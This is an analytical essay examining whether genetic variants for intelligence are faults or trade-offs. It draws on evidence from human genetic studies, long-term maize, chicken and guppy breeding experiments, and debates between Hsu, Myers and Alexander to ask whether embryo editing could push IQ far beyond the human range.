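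## Whether the genetic differences are faults or harmless alternatives

A heritability estimate doesn't show what the genetic differences behind test scores do. A variant may lower scores because it damages a gene that the growing brain needs, in which case replacing it would be a repair. Or it may be one of two forms that work about equally well, so that replacing it would raise scores a little but make something else worse. Mitchell expects most of the differences to be faults. Hsu's forecast requires many variants that someone could replace without losing much elsewhere, whether or not they count as faults.

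How common a variant is helps show whether it is a fault, because natural selection keeps seriously harmful variants rare. A variant that millions of people carry can't have greatly reduced the number of children its carriers had. Geneticists usually call a variant common when it makes up at least 1% of the copies of that stretch of DNA in a population. The best evidence for faults comes from rare variants, but common variants explain more of the differences in scores.

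### Rare variants that damage genes

Faults are easiest to recognise in the few per cent of the genome that carries instructions for proteins. Some variants there cut a protein short, some swap one of its building blocks for another, and some change the DNA without changing the protein. The last kind is a useful control, because if these variants also seemed to lower scores, something would be wrong with the comparison.

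*The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) examined this part of the genome in 454,787 UK Biobank volunteers, counting variants found in fewer than one in 100,000 copies of a gene. Volunteers with more protein-shortening variants did worse on the two-minute reasoning test, reacted more slowly and had less education. The control variants had no link with reasoning or reaction time, and only a tiny one with education, which probably reflects differences between regions or social groups. Protein-shortening variants were linked to the lowest scores when they occurred in genes where such variants are unusually scarce, a sign that selection removes them.

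Chen and colleagues also found eight genes in which protein-shortening variants are associated with markedly lower results on at least one measure. About one volunteer in 1,900 had such a variant in one of these genes, KDM5B. The 79 carriers who took the reasoning test averaged 0.55 SD below other people, equivalent to 8 IQ points. People with two damaged copies of the gene can have an inherited intellectual disability, so the loss grows with the number of damaged copies, and the KDM5B variants are clearly faults. The 8 points may be an overestimate, though, because the researchers picked out the strongest results from about 12,000 genes, and the strongest results are usually partly due to luck.

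Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, tracked the effect through childhood in 6,495 children from ALSPAC. This British study has followed families since the early 1990s and tested IQ at ages 4, 8 and 16. They scored each child by adding up, for every gene in which the child had a rare damaging variant, a measure of how strongly selection acts against losing that gene. Children with higher scores had lower IQs, and the control variants again made no difference. Variants that destroy a protein's function had about three times the effect of those that only alter it.

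At age 4, these variants together explained 1.4% of the differences in IQ, compared with 0.35% for premature birth and 0.18% for illness in the mother during pregnancy. The link was weaker by age 16, and Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for adults. Some of the variants also cause heart defects or poor hearing, so part of the early delay may disappear as doctors treat those problems. The age 4 figures are the least certain, because only 1,012 children took the test at that age and the researchers estimated the other scores from related data.

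The variants also affected some parts of the IQ range more than others. At age 4, gene-destroying variants lowered the bottom of the range about four times as much as the top, although by 16 the effects at the two ends no longer clearly differed. IQ therefore varied more among young children with many such variants than among those with few. Mitchell suggests that some mutations make development less able to absorb accidents, which would produce this pattern, but interactions with other genes or with the home environment could also produce it.

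To check whether differences between families explained the link, the researchers compared 958 children with both their parents. The children's own variants predicted IQ about as well as before, while the parents' variants had no clear effect of their own.

They also found that inherited damaging variants explained 3.5 times as much of the variance as new mutations did. For a population to keep a steady 3.5 inherited faults for every new one, selection must remove about 22% of the copies each generation, so that 3.5 of every 4.5 (the inherited faults plus the new one) are passed on. The earlier worked example used a loss of 0.1%. So the faults that are easiest to recognise are serious ones that last only a few generations, and they are a poor guide to the milder ones that might account for most of the spread.

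An earlier study, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no link between the number of rare protein-changing variants that 1,596 Scots carried and their test scores at age 11 or in old age. But it counted every variant equally, and most such variants do little harm, so they would have hidden the effect of the few that matter.

### Children of related parents

One working copy of a gene is often enough, so some faults do harm only when both copies have them. Geneticists call these faults recessive. They stay hidden in most people but are more likely to do harm when parents are related, because a child can then inherit the same stretch of DNA, with any faults in it, from both sides. Children of first cousins have matching copies of this kind over one sixteenth of their genome, on average.

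In *Directional dominance on stature and cognition in diverse human populations* (2015), Joshi, Esko and colleagues measured these matching stretches in up to 354,224 people. People with more of them tended to have lower test scores and to be shorter. On these figures, the children of first cousins would have about ten months less education than other people. If score-raising and score-lowering variants were equally likely to be recessive, matching copies would raise some people's scores and lower others', leaving the average unchanged. The consistent fall in scores suggests that past selection favoured higher ability and left the harmful variants rare and recessive.

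Johnson, Evans and Keller (2018) warn in *Relationships between estimated autozygosity and complex traits in the UK Biobank* that families in which cousins marry may differ from others in education, income or religion. *Associations of autozygosity with a broad range of human phenotypes* (Clark, Okada and colleagues, 2019) confirmed the drop in general ability in a study of 1.4 million people. It dealt with the problem of family differences by comparing siblings, since chance gives one sibling more matching stretches of DNA than another. The effects among siblings averaged 78% of those in the whole population, and the figure was the same among adopted people. These averages cover many traits, such as height and grip strength, and the sibling data are too sparse to settle the matter for ability alone.

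Clark and colleagues also showed that rare variants do the harm. Two matching copies of a common variant had little effect outside the long matching stretches. The effect came from the stretches themselves, where a person is likely to have two copies of a rare variant. This counts against the idea that selection keeps many variants common because people with one copy of each form do best.

So everyone carries a lot of hidden genetic damage. If having matching copies across one sixteenth of the genome reduces education by ten months, a straight-line extrapolation implies that matching copies everywhere would reduce it by about 13 years, which is more schooling than many people get. But hidden faults don't lower the ability of people whose parents are unrelated, because their other copy works. Repairing the faults would do little for these people, so inbreeding is good evidence that the faults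 exist but weak evidence that intelligence has much room to rise.

### Common variants

Common variants have much smaller effects, and finding them takes very large samples. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* found 148 regions of the genome associated with general ability. Its polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the estimated effects of a person's variants, explained up to 4.3% of the differences among people in other samples. Chen and colleagues report that by 2023 researchers had found nearly 4,000 regions for cognitive function, including those from studies of education.

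The known regions account for only part of the effect of common variants. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that all common variants together explain 20% of the differences in adult scores. Across the 34 traits that Wainschtein and colleagues sequenced, common variants accounted for 68% of the heritability estimated from relatives, and rarer ones for 20%. For education, rare variants made up 43% of the heritability found by sequencing, about twice the typical share. Fluid intelligence has a heritability of 33%. If it lies between the typical trait and education, rare variants explain between 7% and 14% of the differences in its scores, and common variants explain most of the rest of the heritability. On average, only about a fifth of the rare variants' contribution comes from the protein-coding DNA where researchers can recognise damage.

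Mutation-selection balance does not easily explain the common variants. Each child has 70 or so new mutations among six billion letters, so the chance that any given letter mutates is about 1 in 86 million. At balance, a harmful variant's frequency equals that chance divided by the share of copies that selection removes each generation. In the earlier example selection removed 0.1%, which gives a frequency of about 1 in 86,000. Nearly all of the genetic spread would then come from variants that are each carried by only about one person in 43,000.

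When Wainschtein and colleagues added variants rarer than 1 in 10,000 to their sequencing analysis, their heritability estimates typically changed by only about 6%, up or down. They warn that the method is unreliable for variants that rare, and the figure is an average across traits, not a result for ability. Still, an accumulation of very rare faults seems to explain only a small part of the differences between people.

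A harmful variant could settle at a frequency of 10% only if selection removed only about one copy in nine million per generation. Geneticists estimate that for most of our history the breeding population was equivalent to about 10,000 people. In a group that small, chance overwhelms any selection that removes fewer than roughly one copy in 20,000 per generation, so a variant at 10% must have become common in some other way. It may do too little harm for selection to act on, or bring an advantage that makes up for the harm. It may do harm only alongside certain other variants, or it may be an old form that a better one is gradually replacing.

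Some evidence suggests the differences are mild faults. *Molecular genetic aetiology of general cognitive function* reports that the variants associated with ability are concentrated in stretches of DNA that have changed little during evolution, where a change is more likely than usual to cause harm. *Examining the role of common variants in rare neurodevelopmental conditions* notes that the common variants behind lower cognitive performance overlap with those that raise the risk of intellectual disability and developmental delay. Common variants explain about a tenth of the differences in that risk.

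The link between autism and higher scores, described earlier, suggests that at least some variants involve trade-offs. Nobody has yet sorted the roughly 11,000 common variants into faults and alternatives, and their effects are so small that doing so would be very hard.

### Whether selection has finished its work

Better forms may still be spreading if human evolution has not had time to settle. One popular argument is that it can't have had time. On this view, civilisation appeared so quickly by evolutionary standards that our ancestors must have started building it about as soon as they were able to, and it would be a strange coincidence if the most intelligence that evolution could produce were also the least that farming and cities require.

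The history of farming makes this less convincing. People in the Fertile Crescent began growing wheat and barley around 10,000 BC, and people in Mexico began growing maize and squash a few thousand years later, after rising seas had cut the Americas off from Asia. Around ten groups started farming independently. It is hard to believe that intelligence jumped on several continents at once, whereas the end of the ice age affected all of them, so people were probably able to farm long before they did. But the ice age can't be the whole explanation, because it began only about 115,000 years ago, and nobody seems to have farmed in the warm period before it.

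Ancient DNA gives more direct evidence. The geneticist David Reich's group at Harvard compared thousands of ancient genomes from Europe and western Asia with those of living people. Variants that are associated with higher test scores today became more common over roughly the last 10,000 years. The average polygenic score for intelligence rose by about one SD, with most of the increase more than 2,000 years ago.

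The data can't show that average IQ was about 70 nine thousand years ago, as some people have concluded from the group's graph. Among living people, a difference of one SD in a polygenic score that explains 4.3% of the variance goes with a difference of 0.21 × 15, or about 3 IQ points. If only the part of ability that such a score measures had changed, the rise would be about 3 points.

The true rise could also be much larger. If selection favoured ability itself, it would have shifted all the variants that affect ability, including those whose effects the score misestimates. With a heritability of 0.5, a score that explains 4.3% of the variance correlates only 0.29 with a person's full genetic standing. A rise of one SD in the score would then reflect a rise of 1 ÷ 0.29 = 3.4 genetic SDs, or 36 points. But if selection favoured another effect of the same variants, such as better health,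 ability could have changed by any amount, or not at all. Reich's group similarly notes that the scores come from modern industrial societies, so they don't show which traits were useful to early farmers.

The result does show that the frequencies of these variants have changed within a few hundred generations. This counts against the claim that selection had already used up the improvements. It also counts against Crabtree's claim of a decline since 1000 BC, at least in the populations that Reich's group studied.

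Selection appears to have changed direction since then. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that the polygenic score for education fell by about 0.01 SD per decade among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because people with higher scores had fewer children. Clark and colleagues also note that people with less education tend to have more children. The Icelandic decline is about ten times as fast as the ancient rise, but it would still take 1,000 years to lower the score by one SD. The Flynn effect raised test scores by about one SD in 50 years.

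If some lower-scoring forms are older versions that are already disappearing, they are neither recent damage nor part of a trade-off, and replacing them would only speed up their disappearance.

### How far the average person is from a fault-free genome

The frequency of the harmful forms also determines how much room there is above the average. Suppose that N variants affect ability equally and that each has a harmful form, which makes up a fraction p of the copies in the population. As in Hsu's coin-toss argument, each person gets one draw per variant. The average person then has Np harmful forms, and the number varies between people with an SD of √(Np(1 − p)). A genome with no harmful forms has Np fewer than average. Dividing that by the SD gives its distance from the average person:

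Np ÷ √(Np(1 − p)) = √(Np ÷ (1 − p))

The size of each variant's effect cancels out. With 10,000 variants, the formula gives these results:

| Frequency of the harmful form | Harmful forms in the average person | SD of that number | Distance to a genome with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 30 | 300 SDs |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 SDs |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 | 33 SDs |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 10 SDs |
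| 0.001 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 SDs |

Counting both of a person's copies doubles the number of draws and makes each distance about 1.4 times as large.

Hsu's 100 SDs therefore requires harmful forms that are as common as their alternatives. In his toy model, harmful forms have a frequency of one in ten and the distance is 33 SDs. His DNA comparison put pN at 1,600 and p between 0.1 and 0.2, which gives 42 to 45 SDs. All of these distances are far beyond any living person. But the more harmful a variant is, the rarer selection keeps it and the less it adds to the distance, so the figure of 100 depends on the variants that are least like faults.

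As noted earlier, calling the differences faults doesn't by itself lower the ceiling. When harmful forms are rare, 1 − p in the formula is nearly 1, so the distance from the average to the ceiling, in SDs, is close to the square root of the number of faults an average person carries. The ceiling would be no more than six SDs above the average, where Hsu places von Neumann, only if that number were about 36 or less.

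Each SD in the table is an SD of what those particular variants contribute, which is very little for the faults that researchers can recognise. In Malawsky and colleagues' sample, about one child in ten had practically no burden from gene-destroying variants. If such variants are distributed at random, this implies an average of about 2.3 per child, which puts the average child at most √2.3, or 1.5, SDs from having none. Even if these variants accounted for the whole 1.4% of the variance at age 4, one SD would be only 1.8 IQ points, so removing them all would add less than 3 points for the average child.

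Common variants could add far more. If 11,000 of them have effects that follow a bell curve, and the lower-scoring form of each has a frequency of 0.1, which is a cautious assumption, then someone with every higher-scoring form would have a genetic score about 28 SDs above average. Comparisons of siblings suggest that common variants explain 14% of the variance in IQ, which makes one SD of the genetic score worth 5.6 IQ points. The total gain would be about 157 points, compared with 90 points for someone whose IQ is six SDs above average. Nearly all of the headroom that can be estimated from these data comes from common variants, and these are the variants for which it is least clear whether the differences are faults or harmless alternatives.

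### What could make these figures wrong

Variants differ in effect size, which always shortens the distance in SDs, because a few large effects raise the SD much more than they raise the total. If one variant in 100 had thirty times the effect of the others, the 100 SDs in the table would fall to 41. The bell curve in the last calculation already allows for ordinary differences in effect size.

The formula also relies on Hsu's assumption that the effects keep adding up all the way to a genome with no harmful forms. The next section covers the evidence on this from breeding experiments and other sources.

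Some sites may not hold a fault that could simply be removed, because their variants may involve the trade-offs or combinations described earlier. If a tenth of the sites held a fault without these complications, removing those faults would gain a tenth of the distance without drawbacks, or about 16 points in the example with common variants. That would not put anyone beyond the range of living people. A gain of 90 points would require such faults at nearly six sites in ten.

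Some harmful gene variants may have spread to everybody, by chance or because they were once useful. The formula leaves them out, as heritability does, so it could underestimate how much replacing harmful variants would add to ability.

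## Whether favourable variants can be combined beyond the human range

Hsu's figure of 100 SDs and the estimate of 157 IQ points from common variants are both based on the assumption that the effects of variants keep adding up in a genome unlike anybody's. No one has made a person with such a genome, so the closest thing to a test is the results of plant and animal breeders, who have been concentrating favourable variants for more than a century.

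### A century of selecting maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began breeding four lines from one variety of maize, Burr's White, selecting one for more oil in the kernel, one for less oil, one for more protein and one for less. His successors continued the selection, usually planting seed from about the best fifth of the ears. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) describes the results after more than 100 generations.

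Hsu quotes a summary that puts the high-oil and low-oil maize lines 32 SDs apart. The lines moved in opposite directions, so this gap doesn't show how far either was from the original maize. According to Dudley's figures, the lines differed after 61 generations by 140.6 grams of oil per kilogram of kernel, or 34 of the original SDs, so one SD was about 4.1 grams per kilogram.

| Generation | High-oil line (g/kg) | SDs above the start | Low-oil line (g/kg) | SDs below the start |
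|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| 50 | 154 | 26 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 224 | 43 | close to 0 | about 11 |

The low line had to stop falling because oil content can't go below zero. The high line kept rising, and its rise alone is now larger than the gap Hsu quoted. Another source, *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, reports 20% oil in the high line, which would make the rise 37 SDs instead of 43. Protein rose by 15 to 20 SDs.

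This is good evidence for Hsu's view. One variety of maize contained enough genetic variation for selection to raise its descendants' oil content beyond that of any unselected maize. The gain per generation fell only from 2.2 grams in the first nine generations to 1.6 in the last forty or so, and the high-oil line had about as much genetic variation at generation 98 as at generation 69. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 places in the genome contributed to the difference between the oil lines, and that none accounted for more than 2% of it.

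But Hsu's claim concerns variants that already exist, and some of the maize gains may come from mutations that arose during the experiment. Dudley thinks that many variants, each rare in the original maize, could account for the whole response, while another geneticist, Bruce Walsh, argued that new mutations were necessary. For a Virginia experiment that selected chickens for body weight, *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* attributes about 40% of the response to confirmed variants from the founding birds. That is a minimum, because it leaves out variants the researchers could not confirm.

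The maize experiment also shows that gains are hard to forecast. Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, extended the trend lines from earlier generations and found the forecasts badly wrong in at least nine cases out of twelve. But an analysis of the parts of the kernel that determine oil content predicted the high-oil line very accurately. GeneSmith has argued that people can edit genomes successfully with a large dataset, without understanding what each variant does. Leng's results suggest that this approach may be enough to raise a trait, but not to predict by how much.

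### Chickens, cows and racehorses

In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised three kinds of meat chicken on the same feed. Two came from flocks that researchers had kept without further selection since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial breed from 2005. At eight weeks the birds weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. Since the feed was the same, nearly all of the difference must be genetic.

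As a result, many of the modern birds have weak legs or failing hearts, and farmers have to ration the feed of the breeding stock, which would otherwise become too fat to breed well. *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens* explains that this kind of selection tolerates such side effects because a bird's chance of breeding depends almost entirely on the one trait that the breeder measures. *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse* describes a similar mixture of gains and side effects after more than 140 generations. Two lines of mice have litters of more than 20 pups, one runs long distances, and one of the two giant lines is lean while the other is obese.

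Hsu's example is egg-laying. Wild hens lay about one egg a month and farm hens almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild hen ever reached. But a hen needs about a day to form an egg, so farm hens are now close to a limit that nobody could have found by comparing wild hens.

Other traits stopped improving much sooner. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that fruit flies bred for resistance to alcohol vapour withstood it for about 18 minutes after 25 generations, compared with about 8 minutes for unselected flies. Ten more generations of selection increased that time very little.

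Racehorses are the best-known case of a slowdown. Breeders have selected Thoroughbreds for speed for about three centuries, yet the record that Secretariat set in the 1973 Kentucky Derby has stood for more than fifty years. Winning times in the classic English races also improved little in the second half of the twentieth century. But in a 2015 study of a much larger set of British races, Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson found that horses were still getting faster, mainly over short distances. Better riding may explain some of that improvement.

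Oil content and body weight are simple quantities that a breeder can increase while the rest of the organism still functions. Speed depends on legs, heart, lungs and bones that suit one another, so improving one may not help until the others improve too. Reasoning seems more like speed, since it needs memory, attention and many brain regions to work together. That is a reason to expect smaller gains than in maize, but not to expect none, and a gain of seven or eight SDs would be enough to support Hsu's argument.

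### Breeding guppies for larger brains

The most relevant experiment selected guppies for brain size itself. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues published the first results in 2013. They couldn't weigh a guppy's brain without killing the fish, so they let pairs breed, then dissected the parents and kept the offspring of those with the largest or smallest brains for their body size. They repeated this in three separate sets of lines, and after two generations brain size differed by about 9% between the large-brained and small-brained fish.

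The researchers then trained fish to find food by telling apart cards with two and four symbols. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females, but the males didn't differ. The larger brains also had drawbacks. The males' guts were about a fifth smaller and the females' about 8% smaller, and the large-brained lines had roughly 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that one learning test was weak evidence for better cognition in general. The Swedish group has since run more tests on the same breeding lines, and the large-brained fish did better in several of them. Large-brained males learned a maze faster when it led to females, and large-brained females survived more often in artificial streams with a predator. When the researchers repeatedly switched which colour led to food, fish with larger brains learned and remembered better, though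 they were no more likely to use an efficient strategy. The large-brained fish also died younger. In a later experiment the group bred fish for a larger telencephalon, one region of the brain, and these fish did better on tests of self-control, flexibility and working memory.

These results support the finding from human siblings that brain size has some causal effect on ability, but they do little to show how much further ability could rise. The two guppy lines differed in brain size by 9%, so each had moved perhaps 4 or 5% from the original stock, and people's brains commonly differ by more than that. Even with this small change, the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Plentiful food might make up for a smaller gut, in guppies or in people, but the experimenters had fed their fish well. Nobody has yet carried selection for brain size or learning as far as the maize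 breeders carried selection for oil, and no other laboratory has reported an independent set of large-brained guppy lines.

### Why effects can add in living people and not in a new genome

Hsu points out that few people carry two variants that interact, but this doesn't tell us what happens in a genome that combines thousands of variants seldom found together. Hill (2010) makes the same point for breeders in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, explaining that interactions between genes mostly show up as additive variance, so additive variance doesn't prove that the genes' effects are additive.

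How much this matters depends on which form is rare. If the rare form lowers ability and has a frequency of one in ten, about 81% of people have the better form at any two such sites, and 35% have it at any ten. The combination that Hsu wants is then already common in small groups of sites, and selection has had plenty of opportunity to remove forms that work badly together. If the rare form raises ability and has the same frequency, only one person in 100 has it at two given sites and one in 10 billion at ten, so selection has had little opportunity to act on the larger combinations.

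Hsu's assumption that the unfavourable forms are rare makes his case safer, but it also reduces the possible gain from 100 SDs to 33 in his toy model. The more of the supposed gain comes from rare favourable forms, the less anyone knows about how they combine. Even when the favourable forms are common, the evidence covers only small combinations of them. At 100 sites, about one person in 38,000 would have the better form everywhere, and at 1,000 sites nobody would.

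Experiments on plants and animals have found both independent and interacting genetic effects. In maize, a cross between a high-oil and a low-oil line should have an oil content midway between its parents' if effects simply add. Dudley reports that several such crosses fell below the midpoint, which he takes as a sign of interactions. Hill cites a study of the same lines in which about 50 sites acted almost independently of one another. Crosses would also fall below the midpoint if effects multiplied, in which case gains would come more easily as the line improved.

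Geneticists call interaction between variants epistasis. *Estimating directional epistasis* explains that selection speeds up when favourable variants strengthen one another and slows down when they weaken one another. A small difference in how variants combine can have a large effect far from the average. Suppose each of five variants either adds one point to an IQ of 100 or multiplies the score by 1.01. The results are 105 and 105.1, a difference too small for any test to detect. With 500 variants, they are 600 and about 14,500. Neither number is meaningful as an IQ, but the example shows that a rule can fit living people well and still be badly wrong for a genome with hundreds of changes.

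The effect of a variant can also change as the rest of the genome changes. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* found that a variant's average effect in monkeyflowers depended strongly on which other variants the plant carried, and concluded that selection would keep changing these averages. Dudley describes a variant in meat chickens that seemed minor but had a large effect in birds with one genetic background and none in those with another.

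Breeders don't need to predict how variants will act in combination, because they measure every generation afresh. If a variant stops helping, they stop selecting it, even if they don't know it exists. Combinations that make the animal sick or sterile disappear too. Someone who changed 500 variants in one embryo would be relying on effects measured in people with ordinary genomes, and would skip the intermediate generations in which a bad combination could have been noticed. The success of breeding is strong evidence that genomes far beyond the normal range can exist, but much weaker evidence that anyone could specify one in advance.

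GeneSmith offers one human example of genetic effects holding up far from the average, the former American basketball player Shawn Bradley, who is about seven SDs taller than the average man. He doesn't have the pituitary disorder that affects many extremely tall people, and a study of his DNA found an unusually large number of ordinary height-raising variants. His case shows that the effects of such variants can keep adding up in one person. But the researchers chose him because he was so tall. If the effects of the same variants hadn't added up in someone else, that person would have been shorter and nobody would have studied them.

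*Survival of the Curviest* shows the opposite possibility in a computer simulation of evolving populations. In most simulated patients, the condition came mainly from variants whose effects roughly added up, but in the most severely affected, interactions between variants were always the main cause. The simulation models disease, not high ability, so it only illustrates how variants can combine one way in nearly everybody and differently at the extreme.

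### Many small pushes in the same direction

The most specific reason to doubt the additive forecast is that hundreds of changes could push some quantity in the brain, perhaps the level of a chemical signal, past its best value. A reader raised this objection against GeneSmith and kman.

Suppose that 100 variants each raise the signal by one unit, and that each is present in 7% of people, so the average person has seven. IQ is highest with 15 variants, and a person loses 0.1 IQ points times the square of their distance from 15. The average person therefore loses 0.1 × 8², or 6.4 points. Almost nobody has more than 15 variants, so one more would help nearly everyone. A genetic study would correctly report that all 100 variants raise IQ, by about 1.5 points each.

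The first eight extra variants bring the person to the best level, for a total gain of 6.4 points, and each one after that does harm. A person with all 100 would be 85 units past the best level. The formula gives a loss of more than 700 points there, which in practice would mean a brain that didn't work. Adding up the variants' separate effects would instead predict a gain of about 140 points from the 93 missing variants.

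The objection doesn't apply to variants that merely break something. The functions they damage have no best value in the middle, so repairing them is safe however many other repairs the genome receives. For other variants, the risk of overshooting depends on how many separate quantities they affect. If 10,000 variants affect 5,000 quantities, only two act on each, and there is little room to overshoot. If they affect 50, then 200 act on each, and there is much more. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

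In principle, an editor who knew what each variant does could stop before overshooting. The reader who raised the objection also suggested changing 10% of the known variants in some babies, 20% in others and 30% in others, to see where the gains stop. That experiment would expose some of the children to the harm of overshooting.

Researchers could already look for milder signs of overshooting. In the example, the sixth variant adds 1.9 points and the eleventh adds only 0.9, so studies of enough people should find that an extra variant helps less in those who already have many.

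### The race car

PZ Myers, an American biologist, raises a different worry in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*, on Freethought Blogs. He imagines a car designer who cares only about speed. Because nearly every part of a car affects its speed, the designer picks the fastest version of each. The resulting car has no comfort, poor visibility and no safety features, and nobody would want it. Myers thinks that choosing every variant for its effect on IQ would do the same to a person.

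Myers confuses variants with genes when he says that Hsu's 10,000 variants amount to half the human genome. People have about 20,000 genes, but their DNA varies at millions of places, and many variants can affect a single gene. His point still holds, because thousands of variants can hardly all affect only thinking. Hill similarly argues that because so many genes affect height, many of them must affect other traits too.

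Myers also asks why ability has improved so little over the last 100,000 years if it is such a benefit. Ancient DNA evidence published since he wrote weakens that argument, because variants associated with higher scores became more common during the last 10,000 years.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander begins his Slate Star Codex post *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* by strengthening the car comparison. He argues that a variant that raised intelligence without drawbacks should have spread to everyone. One variant he mentions is worth about 0.3 IQ points, and about 20% of both Europeans and Japanese have two copies of the better form. Both forms have persisted in both populations since they separated long ago, so neither form can have had a large advantage.

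Alexander then argues that the facts contradict the prediction. He cites studies in which clever people are healthier and taller than average, whereas they should be sicker, weaker or shorter if intelligence came at the expense of other qualities. A person with an IQ of 115 is 20% more likely than an average person to reach 76, and one study attributes 95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan to genes. People with high scores also have less heart disease, stroke and diabetes, and commit fewer crimes. Among 1.2 million Swedes, those with higher scores were physically fitter.

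Alexander attributes this to several causes acting at once. Some variants simply do damage and make everything worse. Others may protect against infections or save energy, which mattered more to our ancestors than to us. A few may help people with one copy but harm those with two. The remaining variants may involve the trade-offs that Myers expects, hidden by the effects of the others.

### Whether clever people's good health settles the matter

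Alexander's evidence is a good answer to the claim that an IQ of 150 must come with trade-offs, since people with that IQ do well on the whole. He reasons that an embryo edited to have the genes of such a person should have about as many trade-offs as someone who has those genes naturally, which seems right.

It does not resolve the concern about genomes far outside the human range. In an imaginary population, two kinds of variant affect both ability and health. At 1,000 sites, one copy in 100 is a harmful variant that lowers ability and health by 10 units each. At another 1,000 sites, two forms are equally common, and one raises ability by one unit but lowers health by one.

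Rare faults account for most of the differences between these people, so ability and health correlate at about 0.6, and clever people are much healthier than average. Suppose someone then chooses the form that is better for ability at all 2,000 sites. Removing the faults raises each trait by 100 units. Choosing the better form for ability at the remaining sites raises ability by another 500 units and lowers health by 500. One SD of either trait is about 35 units, so the resulting person is 17 SDs above average in ability and 11 SDs below average in health.

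The numbers are invented, but real genomes may follow the same pattern. Intelligence and health may be correlated among living people because rare harmful mutations lower both. But the predicted gains depend mostly on common variants, which may involve trade-offs.

Alexander acknowledges that the drawbacks of intelligence might grow faster than the benefits as IQ rises from 150 to 300. He imagines ten genes that each protect the heart, where giving up the protection of any one would slightly raise intelligence. Losing one would hardly matter, but losing all ten might be fatal.

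With enough data, an editor could choose variants that raise ability without raising the risk of any known disease, and in the invented population this would still remove every fault. This would avoid the harms that researchers have measured, but it would leave fewer variants to choose from and wouldn't reveal any harm that appears only when hundreds of changes are combined.

### Scores that no test could check

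Even a successful attempt would be hard to confirm. An IQ score is a rank, so a test can give a score reliably only if its publisher has tried it on people of that ability. About one person in 2,300 scores at least 150, one in 31,000 at least 160, and one in 650,000 at least 170. GeneSmith concedes that tests could probably be valid up to 150 to 170 at most, and that even that would require larger samples than publishers now use.

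One of the two writers of *How to Make Superbabies* says the aim is about seven SDs above the average, and doesn't expect effects to keep adding up as far as 20 SDs. Seven SDs corresponds to an IQ of 205, or about one person in 780 billion. That is several times the number of people who have ever lived, so no sample could include a comparison group.

Others could still see which problems such a person solves and how quickly, just as von Neumann's colleagues could tell without a test that he was faster than they were. But they couldn't tell whether 300 changes had brought the person to an IQ of 170, 205 or 250, so a forecaster could be wrong by 40 points and have no way of finding out.

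Combinations of variants would also take a long time to test in people. Chicken breeders have gone through as many as 100 generations since the 1950s, while people have had two or three. A child's IQ score at five only roughly predicts their adult score, so anyone who edited an embryo would have to wait about two decades for a clear result, and longer to learn about effects on ageing.

### Results that would favour each side

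The easiest test would compare living siblings whose polygenic scores differ, to check whether an extra favourable variant adds as much IQ at the top of the range as in the middle. Equal gains would support Hsu's view, and shrinking gains would support those who expect overshooting. But the test would cover only a small part of the possible range. In Hsu's coin-toss model, someone three SDs above the average has 150 more favourable variants than the average person, who lacks 5,000. Today's scores also capture only a small part of the genetic differences, so a sibling with a very high score usually isn't as far above average in their total number of favourable variants.

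The same studies could look at health. Myers's worry would be much weaker if, individually, the common variants that raise test scores do not affect other traits or improve them. If most of these variants raise the risk of some illness, Alexander's correlations would be largely irrelevant.

Animal experiments could settle more. Researchers could select guppies or mice for learning, not just brain size, over 50 or 100 generations and test them on unfamiliar tasks. If the animals kept improving to 20 SDs or more while staying healthy on good food, reasoning would look more like oil in maize than speed in horses. If they stopped at four or five SDs, as the flies did with alcohol, the square-root argument would have failed on the kind of trait it was meant for. Researchers could test the forecasts more directly by estimating the effects of variants in ordinary mice, editing 50, 200 or 500 of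 those variants into embryos at once, and comparing the grown animals with the prediction.

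## Prodigies, geniuses and the far end of the scale

Nobody has bred people for intelligence as farmers have bred maize for oil, so every extreme human mind has arisen by chance. Hsu and those who explain genius as an unusual lack of faults both assume that von Neumann was as exceptional as his reputation suggests, but that reputation depends mostly on stories.

### What colleagues remembered

Hsu collects the best-known of these stories. Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics, knew Planck, Heisenberg, Dirac and Einstein, and said that none of them had "a mind as quick and acute" as von Neumann's. He often said this in front of them, and none of them disagreed. Hans Bethe, another laureate, thought von Neumann might belong to "another species, an evolution beyond man". Enrico Fermi told a former student that von Neumann was faster than Fermi by as much as Fermi was faster than the student.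 The mathematician Herman Goldstine once tested von Neumann's memory by asking him how *A Tale of Two Cities* begins. Von Neumann recited the first chapter for ten or fifteen minutes, until Goldstine stopped him.

These witnesses were among the ablest scientists of their time, so their opinion is some evidence of von Neumann's ability. But they mostly describe speed and memory, which are easy to notice in conversation. Depth is harder to see, and in his memoirs Wigner rated Einstein's understanding as deeper than von Neumann's. People also tell such stories about someone already famous and repeat the striking ones, while the occasions when von Neumann was slow went unrecorded.

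No test score is known for von Neumann either. Hsu's guess of six SDs is about the figure you get by assuming that he was the ablest person alive. The world had about 2 billion people in 1930, and in a normal distribution one person in 2 billion is at least 6.1 SDs above average. If a thousand of his contemporaries were just as able but spent their lives as farmers or clerks, he was only about 4.9 SDs above average. The stories about him fit either figure, because his colleagues could compare him only with people they had met.

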